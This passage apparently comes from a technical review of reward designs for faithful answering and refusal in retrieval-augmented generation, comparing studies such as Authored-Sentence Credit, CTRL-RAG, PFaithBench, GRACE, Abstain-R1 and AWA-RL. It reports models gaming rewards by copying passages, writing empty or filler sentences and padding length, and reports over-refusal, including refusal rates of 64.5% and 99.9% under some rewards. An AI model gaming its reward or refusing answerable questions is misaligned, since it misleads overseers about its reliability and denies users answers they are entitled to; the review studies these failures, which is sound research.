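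$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, $s_c - s_a$ is positive and every extra copied sentence raises the reward. The reward can therefore rise without the model's own sentences becoming more reliable.

The researchers count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They sampled answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The checker rejected 4.2% of the copied sentences and 15.3% of the others. At those rates, an answer made up entirely of copied sentences would score 0.958 on average, and an answer with none would score 0.847.

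The checker's higher scores for copied sentences are justified. In a separate collection, human labelers found errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. But copied sentences reveal little about the model's ability to write supported sentences of its own, which the training is meant to improve. Best-of-N selection also favors copying. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers, copying increased for every model and question set they tried.

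### Copying, shortening and refusing

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA. "Empty" is the share of supported, self-written sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of reference answers that appear in the response.

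| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

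Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got worse. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B copied very little, but learned to write sentences such as "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5%.

The KL penalty held the amount of copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would not help, because it would limit good and bad changes alike and training would still favor the highest-scoring answers. They tested only the default strength, so this argument is theoretical.

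The copy penalty was proportional to the share of copied words and just large enough to cancel the average benefit of copying. With this penalty, the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Refusals avoided the penalty because they copy nothing, and the high reward implies the checker accepted most of them as supported, unlike the RAGAS judge in Mohammadi's pilot. Across the study's models and question sets, 47.2% of refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

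DPO also increased copying. When the two answers in each training pair contained almost the same amount of copied text, copying still rose, but only to 44.9%.

### Giving credit only for self-written sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. A sentence must pass three tests to earn credit:

- **It is not a copy**, by the definition above.
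- **It is not empty**, meaning that the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- **The passages support it**, meaning that the checker gives this a probability $p$ above 0.5.

A sentence that passes gets a credit of $1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$, which is 0.58 for a probability of 0.75, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for certainty. All others get zero.

The algorithm then pools the sentences from every answer in the group and standardises their credits, so each sentence has its own advantage. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In the researchers' samples, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported, non-empty, self-written ones, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test ranks last in its group, and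 its advantage is negative if any other sentence in the group earns credit.

For the pump, suppose that A and B each consist of two sentences, that both give the 24 months in their own words, and that the checker is certain about that fact. Two of the six sentences in the group earn a credit of 1:

| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A: 24 months | 0 | +1.41 |
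| A: the documents do not mention seal cover | 0 | −0.71 |
| B: 24 months | 0 | +1.41 |
| B: the seals are covered | 0 | −0.71 |
| C: the refusal | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| D: the copied passage | +1.41 | −0.71 |

Candidate D drops from first to joint last, as intended. But A's honest remark about the seals gets the same penalty as B's invention. The remark fails the support test if the checker rejects it, and if the checker accepts it, the remark will probably fail the test for emptiness, because the question doesn't state whether the seals are covered either.

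The copy test is also awkward for short facts. If the manual reads "The warranty on this pump is 24 months", a model that answers with that sentence gets no credit, even though it is the obvious way to state the fact. ASC is meant for long answers, which leave more room for rewording.

### How well it worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five question sets, three of them held out from training. In the median case, ASC cut the share of self-written sentences without support in the passages by 38%, according to a judge from a different model family. The number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the trained model copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than before. Exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its starting value.

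Scoring each sentence separately would not have been enough without the copy and emptiness tests. When both were removed, the trained model copied more than the untrained model in every combination. Dropping only the copy test raised Qwen3.5-9B's average share of copied words from 22% to 33%, above the 28% it had before training. Dropping only the emptiness test raised its error rate on one of the unseen question sets from 3.7% to 7.5%.

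Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the automatic judge's labels showed. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one self-written sentence from before training and one from after it, without knowing which model had written each. The share lacking support fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a reduction of about a quarter. By the automatic judge's labels, it fell from 27.9% to 17.4% for the same model and question set, a reduction of more than a third. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred ASC 22 times and the untrained model 12 times, with 41 ties, a split that could be due to chance. Two language models used as judges also rated the answers about equal, so ASC seems to make answers more reliable without making them noticeably better overall.

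The clearest drawback of ASC is how it handles questions that the passages can't answer. It gives no credit for declining, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had been right to refuse. The judge preferred ASC's answer in only about a third of these cases. The copy test also compares only words, so a model could reword a passage sentence by sentence and still get credit. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since close paraphrases became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. The models tested were all fairly small, and the researchers trained each competing method only once per model.

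### When copying is what the user wants

Someone who asks for the notice clause in a contract needs its exact words, because rewording could change the meaning. ASC would give the correct quotation no credit. Pham and colleagues accept this and suggest an ordinary faithfulness reward for such uses. But their results are a reason for caution, because plain GRPO produced a lot of copying while exact match fell by 18 points. A reward for quotation also has to check that the quoted passage answers the question.

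Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more from the source text to reduce invented claims. They first looked at six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported claims. They also argue that quoted text serves as its own evidence, because a reader can look for it in the source.

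To make training data, they prompted models to arrange sentences from the passages, to add short links between such sentences, or to revise a draft until it contained enough copied text. They filtered the responses for support, relevance, fluency and copying, then paired the best ones with worse responses for DPO. Where a reference answer existed, they added it to the best high-copying response and added wrong answers to the others, so the model learned which conclusion to draw from the passages as well as how to quote them.

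This training used only 365 questions. On FaithEval, the benchmark by Ming and colleagues in which the expected answer follows a false passage, the trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. However, 241 of the training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues left those out of the test, but the model had still trained on the same kind of question. On a different set of false passages, its lead over methods that had not trained on that set was smaller, at 5 to 9 points. Training also helped when the passages were true, raising average accuracy across three models from 84.5% to 94.4% on two harder sets of questions.

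The two studies agree that copied text is more likely to be supported, but they differ on whether copying is a good way to achieve that. The answer depends partly on the document collection, since a model trained to copy will repeat even an outdated manual word for word. Long and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they warn about biased or incorrect sources.

### Rewarding reliance on the passages

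A faithfulness reward doesn't have to come from a checker. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much more likely the policy is to write an answer when a supporting passage is in the prompt. They calculate the answer's log-likelihood, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, with all the passages present. They then remove each supporting passage in turn and keep the lowest result. The difference is

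$$E(y) = S(y \mid D) - \min_{d \in D^+} S(y \mid D \setminus \{d\})$$

where $S$ is the log-likelihood of answer $y$, $D$ is the full set of passages and $D^+$ is the set of supporting ones. The reward is $E(y)/\sqrt{T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or zero if $E(y)$ is below a threshold. For example, if a 25-token answer has a log-likelihood of −10 with all the passages and −40 without the one about this pump's warranty, then $E$ is 30 and the reward is 30/5 = 6.

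Without the division by $\sqrt{T}$, the policy exploited the reward by writing long, repetitive answers until it reached the length limit. Dividing by $T$ instead prevented this but slowed learning. With $\sqrt{T}$, answers grew at first and then settled at a stable length.

An answer can depend heavily on a passage and still be wrong, so Tan and colleagues also combine the reward with a check for correctness. They rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group, then set it to 0 for incorrect answers. They tested both versions with two Qwen models, each with and without written reasoning. The combined version averaged 80.4% to 85.0% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 77.0% to 83.6% for a reward based on correctness alone. On the benchmark meant to test faithfulness, the likelihood reward by itself beat the correctness reward by 0 to 3.6 points, a less consistent gain than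 the margin of over 3 points described in the paper's text.

The method avoids the cost and errors of a separate checker but has other weaknesses:

- Someone has to label the supporting passages in advance. If there are none, the formula has nothing to remove, so it can't reward a justified refusal.
- Every answer needs several extra passes through the model, which slows training.
- The researchers removed the KL penalty because it worked against the reward.
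- If a passage is false, the reward can penalise a correct answer from parametric knowledge.

The reward also measures how much the model relies on a passage, which isn't quite the same as how well the passage supports the answer. If the model already knew a fact, removing a passage that fully supports it would barely change the likelihood of the answer. But candidate D, which copies the warranty passage, would probably score very well, because the policy would be very unlikely to produce that exact text without the passage. In the paper's token-by-token example, details taken directly from the documents receive high rewards. The paper's main measure is accuracy, which doesn't show whether copying increased.

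### Rewarding faithful reasoning steps

Many systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some search several times while reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer can reinforce reasoning that ignores or misreads the passages, as long as the answer is right.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. They checked whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the results properly, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning. Search-R1, an agent trained only on correct answers, did well on the first check. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, it passed the second only 56% of the time. A version also rewarded for correct formatting answered about as accurately but passed only 24% of the time,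 because it often searched again without discussing what it had found.

The researchers therefore added small rewards for passing the second and third checks, weighted at 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Their reward model for the second check has 14 billion parameters and was trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its judgments matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. They trained the policy with PPO instead of GRPO.

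Rewarding correct answers and proper use of search results gave the best result. Average exact match over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three further runs gave 44.2% to 44.6%. The pass rate for proper use of search results rose from 61% to 70%, but it was measured with the same reward model used in training, so part of the rise may come from the policy learning to pass that model's check.

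Timing also mattered. Zhou and colleagues rewarded only correct answers for one pass through the data, then phased in the other reward. When they included it from the start, the pass rate reached 77% but exact match was only 43.3%, which they regard as reward hacking. That version is still about as accurate as the original agent, so some users might prefer it if the higher pass rate is real.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a small model was trained to answer from supplied passages, GRPO based only on correct answers made its final answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. When the final answer is correct, their method instead rewards each sentence of the reasoning that a checker finds support for and penalises each one that it doesn't. If the answer is wrong, the method penalises the whole reasoning.

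The policy soon learned to get around this by adding true sentences that contributed nothing. The researchers responded with a penalty that grows as sentences keep returning to the same earlier point. They also cut the reasoning off at its first unsupported sentence and had the model try again from there, so that GRPO could compare the bad step directly with its replacement.

With a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters, the share of faithful answers over five question sets rose from 66% to 80%. On one of those sets, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21% to 8%, according to a judge not used for the reward. Most of the improvement seems to depend on restarting from the last good step. The share of faithful answers was only 67% without restarts, but 78% without the penalty for uninformative sentences. Nie and colleagues tested the method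 only on small models, and larger ones may exploit the reward in different ways.

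## Setting the reward for refusing

Authored-Sentence Credit gives no reward for refusing, and models trained on it answered most of the questions they had correctly refused before training. To preserve justified refusals, a reward has to give them a value, and that value determines how sure a model must be before it answers.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong one earns $w$ and a refusal earns $r$. If the model's chance of being correct is $p$, answering earns $pa + (1-p)w$ on average. This is more than $r$ when

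$$p > \frac{r-w}{a-w}$$

With $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, the penalty for a wrong answer sets the threshold:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being correct exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −3 | 75% |

A developer can also raise $r$. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which is about reasoning in general, gives every refusal a fixed reward between 0 and 1 and uses it to control how often the model refuses. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the threshold is $r$.

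The first row of the table rewards only correctness. A refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Suppose GRPO compares eight responses to a question: five refusals, two wrong guesses and one lucky guess. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the update discourages the refusals as strongly as the wrong guesses. If no guess is right, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so a refusal never gets a positive advantage.

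In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) credit the general argument to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, and one of their training runs fits it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model without any unanswerable questions. It answered 67.5% of the answerable test questions correctly, more than any other version they trained, but refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones, down from 9.4% before training. Their reward also penalised needless refusals, so it pushed the model to answer even more strongly than a reward for correctness alone would.

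In RAG, the formula doesn't distinguish answers supported by the passages from correct answers recalled from memory, because $p$ is the chance of being correct for any reason. A threshold high enough to stop answers from memory would also stop many supported ones, so the reward itself has to depend on whether the passages are sufficient.

### The same question with and without the evidence

In October 2026, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* introduced PFaithBench, which poses each question once with sufficient passages and once with insufficient ones. A model should answer in the first case and refuse in the second. Because the question stays the same, question difficulty can't explain a difference in behaviour.

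The 3,344 pairs come from existing datasets. For 1,000 questions that require several facts, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For the rest, Qwen3-32B removed the key information or made it vague, and two postgraduate students discarded rewrites that still contained enough evidence to answer the question. In one pair, the original passage dates the start of compulsory schooling in Massachusetts to 1852, and the rewrite omits the state and the year. A further 791 of the pairs start from passages with a false fact, which the model is supposed to follow.

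The prompt told models to use only the passages and to reply "I don't know" if these were not enough. The researchers report 39 models, but 12 of these appear twice, once with a thinking mode and once without. Based on the averages in the results table, 34 of the 39 over-answered more often than they over-refused, although the text gives 35. The clearest exception was Olmo-3-7B, which over-answered 12% of the time and over-refused 48% of the time.

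Thinking usually made over-answering worse. In the table, a pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly with sufficient passages and refuses without them:

| Models | Thinking | Over-answering | Over-refusal | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, six sizes | Off | 33.7% | 14.5% | 42.6% |
| | On | 59.7% | 3.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | Off | 35.3% | 7.1% | 45.5% |
| | On | 46.6% | 5.1% | 39.6% |
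| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| | On | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

Over-answering rose with thinking on in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen3.5-9B it fell from 32% to 17%, and with thinking on that model had the highest share of correct pairs of any model, 64.4%. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step even with thinking off, so the comparison is between two amounts of reasoning.

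The paper suggests that training on correct answers alone causes the over-answering, which fits the threshold argument. The benchmark can't confirm this because it only compares models that are already trained. Memory is part of the explanation. In one pair, a passage falsely gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan, and Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan", as it should have. Without that sentence, it reasoned from her birth in Cuba and answered "Spanish", which is true but not established by the passage.

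### The mix of answers and refusals in training

The researchers then trained small models with GRPO, using a reward that depends on the passages:

| Response | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal | −1 | +1 |

A model doesn't have access to these labels, so it has to estimate them. Let $s$ be the chance that the passages are sufficient and $c$ the chance of a correct answer if they are. The expected reward is $sc - (1-s)$ for answering and $(1-s) - s$ for refusing, so answering is better when $s > 2/(3+c)$. A second version of the reward also gives −1 to wrong answers when the passages are sufficient, which moves the threshold to $1/(1+c)$. If the model is right half the time when the passages are sufficient, it should answer when $s$ is above 57% under the first version and above 67% under the second.

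The balance of the training data mattered a great deal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B under the first version, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark:

| Training examples with sufficient passages | Over-answering | Over-refusal | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
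| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

An even mix did best here. The paper describes the results under the second version as similar, which is true of the overall pattern but not of every result. With 25% sufficient examples, on the part built from true passages in the ConFiQA dataset, Llama-3.1-8B got 67.0% of pairs right under the first version and 1.4% under the second. Penalizing a wrong attempt less than a refusal seems to help when sufficient examples are scarce.

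An even mix can still teach the wrong lesson if the two kinds of example come from different datasets. In one run, all the sufficient examples were questions that require several facts, and all the insufficient ones were questions about a single passage. The model could earn a high reward by recognising the kind of question, and Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to do so:

| Training data | Several facts: over-answering / over-refusal | Single passage: over-answering / over-refusal |
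|---|---|---|
| Several-fact questions sufficient, single-passage questions insufficient | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| The reverse | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern more weakly. A developer who adds refusals by importing a separate set of unanswerable questions risks teaching the model this shortcut. Using both versions of each question, as Franzone and colleagues did in their legal preference pairs, removes the clue.

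### Rewarding the decision before the answer

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a reward with stages, published in January 2026. A response must first declare whether the passages are sufficient. If so, it quotes the supporting sentences inside an evidence tag, then answers. If not, it uses a different tag, which warns that the passages fall short, and may still offer an answer from parametric knowledge. The reward is

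$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong format} \\ 0.5 & \text{right format, wrong decision} \\ 1.5 & \text{rightly declared insufficient} \\ 1.5 + \alpha E + \beta A & \text{rightly declared sufficient} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ and $A$ measure how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match their references, based on the longest shared sequence of words, and α and β are weights. A correct answer earns nothing extra if the model wrongly declares the passages sufficient. An answer from parametric knowledge under the warning tag also earns nothing extra, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages guessing there.

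If $k$ is the average content reward $\alpha E + \beta A$ on sufficient passages, declaring a set of passages sufficient gives the higher expected reward when $s$, the probability that they are sufficient, is above $1/(2+k)$. This threshold is always below one half, so the reward favours answering. With $k = 1$ the threshold is one third, so a model should answer even if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the evidence is there.

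The training data came from running five retrieval methods, including a random one, on questions from HotpotQA and QASPER, a dataset of questions about scientific papers. Half the examples included the supporting passages, and the other half had distractors in their place. A simpler method that gave the model either supporting passages alone or distractors alone worked less well. On HotpotQA, the match between quoted and reference evidence fell from 70.4 to 45.4 out of 100.

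The results depended on the starting model. On QASPER, training raised the share of insufficient cases that Qwen3-4B flagged from 42.2% to 74.9%, but lowered its correct answers on sufficient cases from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, its flagged cases rose from 60.8% to 66.2% and its correct answers from 89.5% to 91.6%. Llama-3.1-8B was very cautious on HotpotQA before training. Training raised its correct answers from 27.4% to 88.9% but halved the share of insufficient cases it flagged, from 89.2% to 44.6%. The untrained models had three worked examples in the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so small differences mean little.

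Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO on questions from BeerQA that require several facts. They made unanswerable versions by replacing all the supporting passages with distractors, with "NO-RES" as the correct response. The reward is

$$R = \lambda_1\big(\text{Rel}(q, z) - \max_{d}\text{Rel}(q, d)\big) + \lambda_2\, g \pm \phi \pm 1$$

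The term ±φ rewards a correct response, including a correct NO-RES, and penalises any other. Its magnitude grows from 3 to 7 during training. The ±1 term scores format, and $g$ is a general reward model's score for writing quality. The first term compares the relevance of the model's reasoning $z$ to the question $q$ with that of the best single document $d$. The runs used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.8. A KL penalty limits drift.

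The averages over four datasets show how much over-refusal this produced, with and without the relevance term:

| | Untrained | Trained without relevance | Trained with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when evidence is missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Over-refusal, evidence only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Over-refusal, evidence and distractors | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers, evidence only | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
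| Correct answers, evidence and distractors | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

The correctness term gives a wrong answer and a needless refusal the same score, as in the second PFaithBench reward, so its threshold is also $1/(1+c)$. A model that answers only 43% of questions correctly when it has the evidence should therefore refuse unless it is about 70% sure the evidence is there. This would make a weak model cautious and may explain part of the over-refusal.

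The relevance term helped, but probably not by checking evidence. For a given question and set of documents, the best document's score is the same whatever the model writes, so responses differ only in how relevant their reasoning is to the question. Reasoning from memory can be very relevant. Reasoning that leads to an answer may also score higher than reasoning that leads to a refusal, which would explain why both justified and needless refusals became less common.

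### The cost of a needless refusal

Abstain-R1, published in April 2026, sets separate rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. A correctly formatted response earns 1 point, and the rest depends on the question:

| Response | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | −1 | +1 |
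| "I don't know", without it | −1 | +0.3 |

A 3-billion-parameter checker compares the explanation with a reference.

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then ran GRPO on pairs from a set of 50,000 in which one version of a problem lacks something needed to solve it. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. They tried three penalties for refusing an answerable question:

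| Penalty | Correct answers | Over-refusal | Refusals of unanswerable questions | Refusals with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The threshold argument predicts the jump in over-refusal when the penalty is zero. Suppose the model gets 60% of answerable questions right and gives the right explanation in 80% of justified refusals. A justified refusal then gets an average reward of 0.86. With no penalty, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance that a question is unanswerable passes 41%. With a penalty of −1, that threshold rises to 65%. The argument doesn't explain why the model refused more unanswerable questions at −1 than at −0.5, but that difference may be noise.

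Learning to refuse lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 10 points. The final model got 57.2% right, while the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5%. The researchers conclude that their method preserves performance on these questions because they compare the final model with the untrained one, which got 48.8%.

### A refusal reward based on ability

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train agents that search Wikipedia several times before answering. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal earns an amount that varies by question. Their method, AWA-RL, was published in July 2026. It first measures how often a model trained without refusals answers each question correctly. If that rate is $p$, the starting reward for refusing is

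$$r = 1 - \max(p, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The paper's "courage" factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes refusing less attractive. At γ = 0.2, the reward for refusing, $r$, is 0.45 on a question the model almost never gets right, 0.28 at a success rate of 20% and 0.13 at 50%. The paper compares $r$ with $p^{\gamma}$ to show when answering gives the higher reward, but the average reward for answering is the success rate $p$ itself. The actual break-even point at γ = 0.2 is therefore a success rate of about 25%.

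The method then corrects $r$ during training by comparing the actual refusal rate with the rate expected from the success rates. Suppose the expected rate is 25% but the policy refuses half the questions. The correction lowers a question's starting reward of 0.28 to about −0.15, so a refusal earns less than a wrong answer. If the policy refuses only 10%, the correction raises the reward to about 0.71. Rounding and averaging over recent steps keep the reward from changing abruptly.

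The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions. These results are for a model that had first learned to search from worked examples:

| Reward for refusing | Correct, of all questions | Refused | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

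AWA-RL beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures of correctness. The AWA-RL setting used in this comparison was the best of six on these same results, so its advantage may be a little smaller elsewhere.

Without the worked examples, a fixed refusal reward of 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusing being much easier than searching. GRPO's standardisation probably contributes, because it can make even a small reward strongly reinforce refusing. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth is a refusal worth 0.05, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer worth 1 would get in its place. AWA-RL avoided the collapse from the same starting point, with 24.6% refusals and 45.9% correct answers.

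### When the passages and the model's memory disagree

A reward suits RAG if the right decision changes when the evidence is removed, even for a question the model can answer from memory. The table compares the designs on that point, leaving out rewards for format, reasoning and citations:

| Reward | Correct answer from memory, evidence missing | Refusal, evidence missing | Refusal, evidence present |
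|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PFaithBench training | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| GRACE | 0, if declared as supported | 1 | 0 |
| Rajapakse and de Rijke | −φ | φ | −φ |
| Abstain-R1 | 0 | 0.3 or 1 | −1 |
| AWA-RL | 1 | $r$ | $r$ |

PFaithBench training, GRACE and the small-model study all reward the model for answering or refusing, whichever fits the passages. Abstain-R1 also bases its reward on the information supplied, but its reinforcement learning used problems without retrieved passages. Its reward could carry over to RAG, although the study doesn't test that.

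AWA-RL ties the reward for refusing to the model's ability to answer the question. Suppose the warranty passage for the pump is missing, but the model correctly answers "24 months" from memory 90% of the time. At γ = 0.2, the reward for refusing starts at 0.02 and answering earns 0.9 on average, so the reward favours the unsupported answer. Now suppose the passage is present, but the warranty is in a table that the model misreads 90% of the time. Refusing earns 0.37 and answering earns 0.1 on average, so the reward favours refusing even though the passage contains the answer.

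This is less of a fault in a search agent than in a system with fixed passages. An agent often fails because its searches found nothing, so its success tends to depend on whether it found evidence. The training also rewards citing documents that cover every step of the answer. But the refusal reward for a question doesn't depend on what a particular search found. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the refusal reward may encourage refusals on subjects where language models are weak, such as minority cultures, and a good passage on such a subject would not change that reward.

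None of these rewards has a category for the pump question, where the passages answer one part but not the other. Abstain-R1 comes closest because it gives extra credit for naming what is missing. But that credit requires a full "I don't know", so Abstain-R1 would favour a better-explained version of candidate C over candidate A.

### Wrong labels, set phrases and familiar tests

A reward tied to the passages depends on accurate sufficiency labels. The students who checked the single-passage questions in PFaithBench threw out 238 of 1,000 rewrites because the passage still contained enough evidence. Nobody checked the training examples, which came from the same procedure. If their error rate is similar and half the examples are rewrites, about 19% of the single-passage training examples that contain the answer are labeled "insufficient", and a correct answer to any of these receives a reward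 of −1. This alone shouldn't make refusing the best policy. But if the faulty rewrites have something in common, such as stating the answer in different words, the model could learn to refuse when it sees that kind of passage.

GRACE's labels can be wrong in the same way as RAGferee's, because they depend only on whether the annotated evidence is present.

Tests that look for a set phrase can also easily miscount refusals. On QASPER, the untrained Qwen3-4B refused 5.6% of insufficient cases by exact phrase, but 42.2% according to a judge that read the responses. The trained model scored 74.9% by both measures because it had learned the expected format. Training therefore appears to add 69 points by exact phrase, compared with 33 by the judge's count. Rajapakse and de Rijke warn that their fixed NO-RES string may not carry over to conversation.

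A test that resembles the training data can also overstate the gain. Liang and colleagues built their main test from the same sources and with the same procedure as their worked examples. On that test, Abstain-R1 raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. On two outside benchmarks, refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. The untrained model reached 59.2% on the main test when given five examples in the prompt, so much of the improvement there may come from learning what kind of reply the test requires.

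The small-model study shows the same risk for needless refusals. When the prompt contained only supporting passages, the final model needlessly refused 8.8% of questions from BeerQA, the dataset it was trained on, but 18.0% on BioASQ, 31.6% on PubMedQA and 54.6% on StrategyQA. A developer who tested only on BeerQA would have seen a rise of only 1.3 points from the untrained model's 7.5%.
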